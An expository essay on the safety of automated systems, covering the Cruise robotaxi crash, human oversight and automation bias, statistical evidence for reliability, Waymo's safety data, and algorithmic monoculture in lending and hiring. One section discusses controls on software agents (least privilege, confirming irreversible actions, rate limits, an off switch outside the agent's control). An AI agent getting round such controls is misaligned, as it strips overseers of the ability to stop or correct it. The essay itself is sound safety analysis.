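The woman had entered a pedestrian crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan struck her and threw her into the path of the taxi, which hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour. According to an analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024), the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

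The software chose its fallback based partly on where the taxi had been hit. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to determine this detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. It therefore ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and the taxi drove on. Exponent's review of the maintenance records found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the crash.

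The robotaxi stopped dragging the pedestrian because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which triggered a stop intended for malfunctions. The software never identified a person under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. A check on the car's mechanics limited her injuries after the software failed to detect her under the car, which is a good argument for barriers that use different signals.

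The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that this means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, and a whole fleet stopped in traffic can block a district. Moving is much more dangerous after the sensors lose track of a person directly in front of the car. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for advice from remote staff, which seems right because a short wait would only have delayed traffic.

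Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the driving system and described a software update that would have kept the taxi where it was. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said that a vehicle moving after a crash can worsen injuries or cause another crash. Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

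By the time of the accident, Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. If the estimate was right and the rate was constant, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 5 to 39 percent. At those odds, the accident was unsurprising for a company that planned to drive many more miles, though Cruise's chief executive called it an "extremely rare event".

A fallback state has to suit the hazard that triggers it. Closing the reservoir's gates completely would protect the campers from a surge but could dry out the river's spawning beds. Leaving them slightly open protects both, so it is the better choice when the controller fails. If a flood is already reaching the campsite, the operator may have to close the gates completely and accept the harm to the fish.

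### When a person can intervene

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They could not have prevented the dragging from there. Exponent puts the typical time a driver needs to respond to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds, even before the brakes take effect, and that driver is already at the wheel. The taxi had moved off after 1.83 seconds. For human intervention to work,

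time to raise the alarm + time to decide + time to act < time until harm.

At the reservoir, a surge takes half an hour to raise the river at the campsite. If the alarm sounds after five minutes, the operator needs ten to check the cameras and decide, and the gates take ten to close, five minutes remain. An operator who first had to drive in from home would probably be too late. The limiter gives the operator more time because the river rises more slowly when the gates open more slowly.

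Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

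People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had members of the public and a sample from West Point, the US Army's military academy, identify aircraft with advice from an AI system. Automation bias, in which people gave up their own answer for incorrect advice, occurred at a rate of 9.0 percent in the public sample and 3.9 percent at West Point. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, was more common, at about 45 percent in both. An operator who similarly distrusts a flood alarm may fail to act on it. The study did not measure how often people overlook a danger because the machine has given no warning.

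Many experiments on automation bias probably exaggerate it for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When the bias did appear among experts doing realistic tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker.

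AI errors can mislead even experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

How many errors a reviewer finds also depends on what the reviewer can check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in drafts about company finances and limited how many lines of the original accounts an AI reviewer could look up. The reviewer caught no errors without a lookup, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. A person who sees only an agent's summary also has nothing to compare it with, although these percentages do not apply to people.

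People who review only what a machine flags will miss the errors it cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food assistance payments, using assumed detection rates. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the accuracy target if the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect. If it flagged all of them, only 21 did, because there were some types of error the AI could not detect. When staff also carried out ordinary review, which covers unflagged cases, the numbers rose to 25 and 27 respectively. Similarly, an operator who checks the gauges only during alarms will not notice that the level monitor has stopped working.

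### The case for human oversight

The best reason to keep people involved is that they can respond to dangers that no rule covers. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have realised the taxi had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and might have braked before the first impact. At the dam, an operator could see forty tents on a camera even if neither office had told the other about the campsite.

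The amount of oversight has to fit the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who watch and intervene in exceptional cases, and people who set objectives and review overall results. The reservoir controller moves the gates about 1,000 times a year, or about three times a day, so an engineer could approve each movement, but no engineer could approve each decision of a system that makes 1,000 an hour.

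If the operator only responds to alarms, it is probably too optimistic to assume they will miss just one in ten. If the limiter and the monitor are independent, the operator will face one real emergency in 100,000 years. If the river gauge gives one false alarm a month, the operator would get more than a million false alarms for each real one, and few people would keep taking the alarms seriously.

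Unannounced drills would keep operators in practice and show how many alarms they miss. Operators also need the authority to close the gates without asking the operations office, which might put its schedule first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs, and notes that early experience strongly shapes later behaviour. New operators could therefore train on a simulator in which the controller makes mistakes from the start.

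### When harm has already begun

A company's emergency response can fail even if somebody there knows about the accident. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services after the San Francisco crash. A bystander called about two minutes after the impact. Responders arrived six minutes later and used the taxi's connection to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman.

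Cruise first classified the crash as minor and did not raise that rating for about two hours. Most of the company learned of the dragging from an engineer's message at 3:45 the next morning, although Koopman thinks the remote staff had known almost at once. Cruise had a written plan for such incidents, but one employee told the investigators that staff had abandoned it because it involved too much manual work. Koopman recommends regular practice and wants remote staff to call the emergency services whenever they have any reason to suspect an injury. He cautions that the reports Cruise commissioned probably present its conduct as favourably as possible.

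At the reservoir, the river gauge could sound the siren automatically, so the warning would not depend on a tired operator. Campers would still need to know what the siren means and which way to walk in the dark. The flood calculation excludes the siren, so any lives it saves are an extra safety margin. The siren cannot protect the fish eggs, which depend entirely on the barriers that hold back the water.

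### Barriers for software agents

Agents that work with files, messages and payments need the same kinds of barriers. Least privilege means that an agent has access only to what its current task requires, and loses that access when the task ends. An agent that drafts invoices, for example, does not need permission to pay them. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account, a login used by programs. Least privilege weakens whenever someone adds a permission for convenience and does not remove it.

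A person should confirm any irreversible action before an agent takes it. The confirmation request has to show exactly what the agent will change, because otherwise the person is approving a description that may be wrong. Confirmation also takes human attention, which many companies already depend on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation.

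The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. The gap may reflect how well each system identified the tasks it was likely to fail.

People who must approve 200 of an agent's actions a day will soon do so out of habit. If only five of those actions are irreversible, the agent should ask about those five. Making actions reversible is often better still. Software can keep deleted files for 30 days or hold a payment until the evening, so that someone has time to restore the files or cancel the payment. Limits on quantity also reduce the damage an error can do. An agent that can delete only ten records an hour cannot empty a large database in a morning. Neither measure helps once the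 agent has published a secret, because people may copy it within seconds.

The last resort is to shut the agent down. The off switch has to be outside the agent's control and stop everything the agent has started, including scheduled jobs and other agents. Shutting down does not reverse completed actions, and it can cause harm at the wrong moment, for example between taking money from one account and paying it into another. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback state for software too. For a payment agent, the shutdown procedure could complete or cancel the current transfer, block new ones, and then remove the agent's access to the accounts.

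## How much evidence a claim of reliability needs

The flood calculation for the invented reservoir assumed that the gate-speed limiter and the level monitor each fail once in 100 demands. The water authority needs evidence for both figures. The simplest evidence is a run of tests without a failure, and a short calculation gives the number of tests needed.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. Then

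chance of no failure in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np).

The authority wants a test that a system this bad would seldom pass. If it accepts a 5 percent chance of being fooled, exp(−np) has to equal 0.05, so np is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Therefore

trials needed for 95 percent confidence ≈ 3 / p.

Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The reservoir controller moves the gates about 1,000 times a year, so three years without a dangerous command would be enough. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 342 years.

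Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) because some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They concluded that testing alone cannot establish such a low failure rate. They also considered good engineering practice, the decline of failures during debugging, and models that combine the reliability of a system's parts. They found that these can add confidence, but that even all of them together are not enough. A system may be that reliable, but nobody can demonstrate it in advance. The safety standard IEC 61508 nevertheless highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, however, that another part of the standard acknowledges that very high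 reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Ninety-five percent confidence does not mean a 95 percent chance that the system is good enough. Suppose the authority tests 100 controllers, of which 10 never fail and 90 fail once in 1,000 commands. After 3,000 commands each, all 10 good controllers pass, but so do four or five of the bad ones. Nearly a third of the controllers that passed are bad.

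A system also needs a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system with a failure rate equal to the limit passes 5 percent of the time, while one with a tenth of that rate passes 74 percent.

The trials must be independent and resemble real use. If the controller's dangerous errors come from unfamiliar storms, all the commands it issues in one storm may be right or wrong together. Three years with 60 storms then count as 60 trials, and the authority can claim only that the controller mishandles fewer than 5 percent of storms. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a very long run without failures can even lower confidence. This can happen if the assessor doubts that the trials are independent and started with too little confidence in the system, because a long spell of easy conditions may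 then explain the run better than a safe system does.

Under the rule, several modest barriers are easier to verify than one that is nearly perfect. The authority can test the limiter and the monitor 300 times each and give the operator 30 unannounced drills, a total of 630 tests. It would take 300,000 tests of the three together to show that they let through fewer than one dangerous command in 100,000. But the 630 tests do not show that the barriers fail independently, so the authority needs other evidence for that.

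### Deaths per mile

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied the same rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

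Showing an improvement takes much longer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites RAND's estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that they are 20 percent safer than human drivers. If the cars were that much safer, about 43 people would still die during the test.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to 275 million, but it does not complete the test, because the rule of 3/p holds only if there are no fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars have been in some, whoever caused them. With *k* deaths, the regulator has to calculate how many miles a fleet with the human death rate would need to drive before its chance of having *k* or fewer deaths fell to 5 percent.

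| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The national rate is also the wrong comparison for taxis in five cities, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference.

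### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner. By its own comparison, Waymo has had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

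With only three crashes, luck could affect the result. Waymo calculates 95 percent confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. For three crashes, the exact interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with a benchmark of 58, that is a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. Even an 85 percent reduction is large, so chance is a poor explanation. But the interval does not account for errors in the benchmark.

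Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city.

It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A taxi company's records show how often its own cars crash, so comparing that rate with total crashes per mile would make the taxis look twice as dangerous as they are.

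People do not report every crash to the police. For crashes with any injury, Waymo corrects for this with NHTSA's estimate that police records miss 32 percent of them. It makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries, and any effect of this would favour the human drivers.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. This makes it suitable for judging whether the taxis reduce injuries compared with today's traffic, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. An insurance study over 25 million miles found 92 percent fewer injury claims against Waymo than against the average vehicle, and 90 percent fewer than against recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo described the study as still under peer review. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

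Waymo did the main analysis itself, using crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Outside reviewers have therefore examined the methods Waymo uses now, but the published study covers only about a fifth of the current mileage.

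The result has changed little with more miles. Waymo (2026) reported a 92 percent reduction at 170 million miles, and Quartz reports 94 percent at 220 million. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that critics want more independent evaluations. These are good reasons not to apply the percentage to a snowy mountain road, but weaker reasons to doubt that Waymo's taxis have caused fewer serious injuries in the cities where they operate.

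### The school buses

An average over millions of miles can hide a failure that happens only in one rare situation. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo taxi failed to remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a television station showed a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, and that NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own bus footage. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the district found 20 cases since August. In some of them, the taxi accelerated past the bus while children were getting on or off.

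Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed the problem, because the taxis had not hit anyone. The company's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), lists 12 citations and no collisions. By the calculation for tests without a failure, 20 passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision is below about 14 percent on each pass. That evidence is far too weak when the people at risk are children crossing a road.

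Waymo installed new software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall on 2 December. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that school officials pointed to at least three more cases after the repair. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 cases by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

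The repair did not eliminate the failure, and the counts do not show whether it made the failure less frequent. There were 14 cases in the roughly 11 weeks before 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district about its software updates, and 10 in the 10 weeks after, which included the Christmas holidays. To turn these counts into rates, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses the taxis met in each period. They would also need the rate for human drivers, who pass school buses illegally too. Waymo's safety board reviewed information on that rate before it decided on the recall.

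The overall figure also averages over differences between kinds of crash. Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Its crash rates leave out harm that involves no injury or damaged car, such as a fleet blocking streets during a power cut, and they don't count the animals that driverless cars hit.

### Whether a system is improving

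Companies often support a claim of progress with a falling failure rate. Pan and colleagues tested this with 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported from public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from self-driving mode, for example when the test driver takes over, and need not involve a crash. For each company, they fitted the model

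expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × exp(a + b × month),

where a negative *b* means that disengagements per mile are falling.

For Waymo, with 224 disengagements, *b* was −0.021, an estimated fall in the disengagement rate of about 2 percent a month, or 40 percent over two years. If disengagements were independent, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, was 0.011, so the evidence for an improvement was borderline.

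But Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. Disengagements may have clustered because of difficult routes, for example, or changes to the company's fleet. Clustered events provide less information, so the 224 disengagements gave only about as much information as 110 independent ones would have. Allowing for this raises the standard error to 0.016. The monthly change could then be anything from a 5 percent fall to a 1 percent rise, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

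Cruise's rate fell by about 7 percent a month and Pony AI's by about 14 percent, and both trends remained clear after the same correction. Cruise had the statistically clearest improvement of the four companies, yet four years later one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Disengagement counts depend partly on when a test driver chooses to take over, and they leave out any danger the driver does not notice. Zhao and colleagues consider their trend useful for planning but not as a basis for safety decisions.

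### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a car's safety before it drives on public roads, and Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge. They give each possible failure rate a prior probability, then adjust the probabilities as test results come in. But hardly anyone can defend a complete set of prior probabilities, and when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that set.

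In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can defend. The method then finds the least favourable probabilities consistent with those statements. Zhao and colleagues imagine an assessor who is 90 percent confident, before any road tests, that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor has no view on how to spread the other 10 percent. The least favourable choice puts all of it just above the death rate for human drivers, because a car that only just misses the requirement is the hardest to detect in testing.

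The odds that the car is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because a bad car is a little less likely to complete it:

odds after n miles = 9 × exp((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × n).

The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If the assessor starts out only 10 percent confident, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles to reach 19 to 1.

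Under this method, good evidence from before the road tests strengthens the case for reliability, but the conclusion also depends on that evidence. A company's belief in its product is not enough to justify starting at 90 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from simple safety systems that can stop the car without relying on a learned model, since engineers can check these by established methods.

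If there is a single death, the distance required by the same method rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in the ordinary calculation. The assessor has stated only that a good car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, so a good car might almost never kill anyone. If so, a death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

The result also depends on what the records contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. As long as the monitor has had no failures, the result is the same whether or not the log would have distinguished the two types.

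After a failure, the amount of evidence needed depends heavily on whether the assessor takes the type of mistake into account. In the paper's example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who considers the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95 percent confidence. If the log records only that something went wrong, the calculated number is about a thousandth of that. In a stricter version, the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two types of mistake. If the monitor makes a mistake of that type, no number of correct decisions is enough, because under that possibility only a bad monitor could have made it.

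These figures illustrate the mathematics and do not describe a real monitor, but they show that a vague record can lead even a deliberately pessimistic assessor to a more optimistic conclusion than a detailed record would. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the worst. For the reservoir, it would be much simpler to record whether the level monitor missed a surge or stopped the gates unnecessarily.

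### When the software changes

A test record describes the version of the system that was tested. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. If the August release introduced the problem, no amount of earlier driving could have revealed it.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's driving record can count as evidence for a new version. If the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death, the amount that counts depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse.

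| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

The last figure is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start, because the assessor had 90 percent prior confidence in the old version's safety but knows only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. If engineers can justify separate confidence in the new version, they should include it.

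Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too few for most comparisons. That is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on injuries, but it does not show that the latest release is safe. In March 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, so a version in use for six weeks would cover about 24 million. Human drivers would have had about five serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a version with none would probably be better at avoiding them. The same comparison for deaths would need more than ten times that distance, even if nobody died.

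### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo says its safety case explains the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. The company uses the safety case to justify a release and later compares it with the crash record.

Part of a safety case for the reservoir might look like this.

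| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter fails less than once in 100 demands | 300 tests without a failure | All the tests took place with the lake low |
| The limiter and the monitor do not fail together | Separate gauges and wiring, checked by inspectors | Both gauges have the same manufacturing defect |
| The controller issues at most one dangerous command in ten years | Records of past storms and the internal check's results | The forecasting model or the climate changes |
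| Campers can leave within half an hour | Unannounced evacuation drills at night | The site admits more people than took part |

The last column matters most, because an argument made only of supporting evidence can look complete when it is not. Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, an approach that makes authors address such objections, or "defeaters", explicitly. Statistical results can support individual claims in the argument. Pan and colleagues also want every reliability case to state its limits and the changes that would require new evidence.

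Like any hazard analysis, a safety case can leave out a danger nobody thought of. The company that writes it wants to release the product, so someone independent should look for missing claims as well as weak evidence. Waymo's process did not prevent the release of software that drove past school buses.

Writing the argument down also shows which evidence remains valid after an update. If the authority replaces its forecasting model, it can still rely on the results of the limiter tests and the evacuation drills, as long as the new model does not make the controller open the gates in situations those tests did not cover.

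## Harm to society from errors that many systems share

A safety case usually describes one system, but errors in any copy of that system can harm people. If 1,000 water authorities installed the invented reservoir's controller, which issues a dangerous command once in ten years on average, they would face about 100 dangerous commands a year in total, even though each authority could fairly call them rare. The copies also share a forecasting model, so they can make the same error at the same time. If ten of the dams stood on tributaries of one river and the model misjudged a storm over all of them, ten surges could reach the same town in one night.

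### Five lenders

Sharing a model can do harm even when it adds no errors. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse 5 percent of applicants, and that a million people who could repay a loan apply to all five. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five lenders refuse the same person is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 0.3 people in a million. If the lenders all use one model, they all refuse the same 50,000 people.

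| Source of the errors | People whom at least one lender refuses | People whom all five refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent models | 226,000 | 0.3 |
| Five models that share a fifth of their errors | 194,000 | 10,000 |
| One model | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The lenders make 250,000 wrong refusals in every row, so their accuracy figures would be identical. When they all use one model, 176,000 fewer people are wrongly refused at least once, but 50,000 cannot borrow at all. That is a worse outcome if the loan matters, because a person refused by every lender may lose the house, whereas a person refused by only one loses an afternoon applying to the next.

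Even partial sharing causes much of the harm, as the middle row shows. One independent competitor helps a great deal, because a sixth lender with its own model and the same error rate will accept all but 2,500 of the 50,000.

### How a better algorithm can give worse results

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces. This shared reliance is called algorithmic monoculture, a term taken from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. The paper shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse in normal times, even without a shock comparable to a crop disease.

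In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

An invented case shows how this can go wrong. Three people apply to two hospitals, and only one of them would make a good surgeon. A human evaluator ranks her first half the time, second a quarter of the time and last a quarter of the time. The algorithm ranks her first 60 percent of the time, and second or last 20 percent each. If both hospitals use the algorithm, one of them hires her unless she comes last, so her chance is 80 percent. If each hospital uses its own evaluator, the one that chooses first picks her half the time. When it misses her, the other has a 62.5 percent chance of picking her from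 the remaining two. Her chance of a job is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 81.25 percent.

Both hospitals will still adopt the algorithm, because each has a better chance of hiring her with it, whatever the other does. If its competitor uses the algorithm, a hospital has a 40 percent chance with the algorithm and 37.5 percent with its own evaluator. If its competitor uses an evaluator, the chances are 47.5 percent and 40.6 percent. So each hospital ends up with a 40 percent chance, slightly less than the 40.6 percent it would have had if neither had adopted the algorithm.

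The loss in this case is small, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks her first 65 percent of the time and otherwise ranks her second or last equally often. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under their assumptions, however accurate the humans are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect, but they do not show how often real algorithms have it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss of welfare in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's measure of welfare is the total quality of the people hired, which can be high even if every firm turns away the same person.

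### People whom every employer rejects

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines whether monoculture leads to "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get the same result from every decision-maker. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used software from one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. The vendor had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model. It also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

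Of the people who applied to four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10 percent from all four. On average, it recommended rejecting 41.8 percent of a position's applicants, so independent decisions at that rate would have rejected only about 3 percent from all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten. The researchers made their own comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain.

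They then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But to get their chance of being rejected from every position below 0.1 percent, people would have had to apply to about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Some of these shared rejections may have been correct, since several employers would likely reject an applicant who is poorly suited to a type of work. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment coincided about as often as chance predicts, but the researchers had deliberately made the applicants equally appealing. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from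 the effect of real differences between people.

Language models may exclude more applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. Random selection would have left out about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰). The share was somewhat higher when all firms used models from the same company. This simulation also did not measure who was suited to the job, and random selection is a weak baseline because any two competent recruiters will agree to some extent.

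*Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines who is excluded. Its test gives a model two applicants for a vacancy and alters a profile to signal, for example, that the applicant is an older white man. The paper concludes that language models share biases that lead them to exclude some groups more often than others. If that holds in real hiring, an applicant could not escape one employer's bias by applying to another.

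### The case for sharing a model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared ranking shuts anyone out. When the first firm hires the top candidate, everyone else moves up the list for the next firm, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. This argument is good where each employer has a fixed number of jobs to fill. It is weaker where the software applies a cut-off, as pymetrics did, and it hardly applies to lending, because a lender can refuse everyone below a certain score, and these people do not move up when somebody else gets a loan.

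A shared model may also be more accurate, because five lenders can pool their data and pay for better engineers. Suppose a million people each apply to all five lenders, and the shared model wrongly refuses 1 percent of them, while separate models would each wrongly refuse 5 percent. Sharing the model cuts the number of wrong refusals from 250,000 to 50,000, but raises the number of people wrongly refused by every lender from almost none to 10,000. If being refused by all five lenders is 25 times as bad as being refused by one, the two arrangements do equal harm. The shared model is probably better for small personal loans but may well be worse for first mortgages.

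A single shared model is also easier to audit than several separate ones. Bommasani and colleagues could study 156 employers only because one vendor held the records and could rerun its models. The vendor's earlier analysis had combined all positions and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found such a gap for Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions, which received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A vendor that corrects its training method can help applicants to all its customers, but its mistakes can spread just as widely. The audit also required the vendor's consent.

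Keeping an independent way to appeal would preserve most of these advantages. If staff who had not seen the shared model's score reviewed its 10,000 wrong refusals and reversed 80 percent of them, 2,000 people would remain shut out. The reviewers would have to use different evidence, such as rent payments, or they could repeat the model's mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

Systems that share a fallback state can also stop at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless taxis spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

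Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these requests out of caution when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

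Delays grow quickly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and eight arrive, the wait is short. If 20 arrive, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request joins a queue of 300 and waits 30 minutes. (These figures are invented, because Waymo would not tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.)

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another on their way to a burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, so the process for clearing stuck cars was overloaded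 too.

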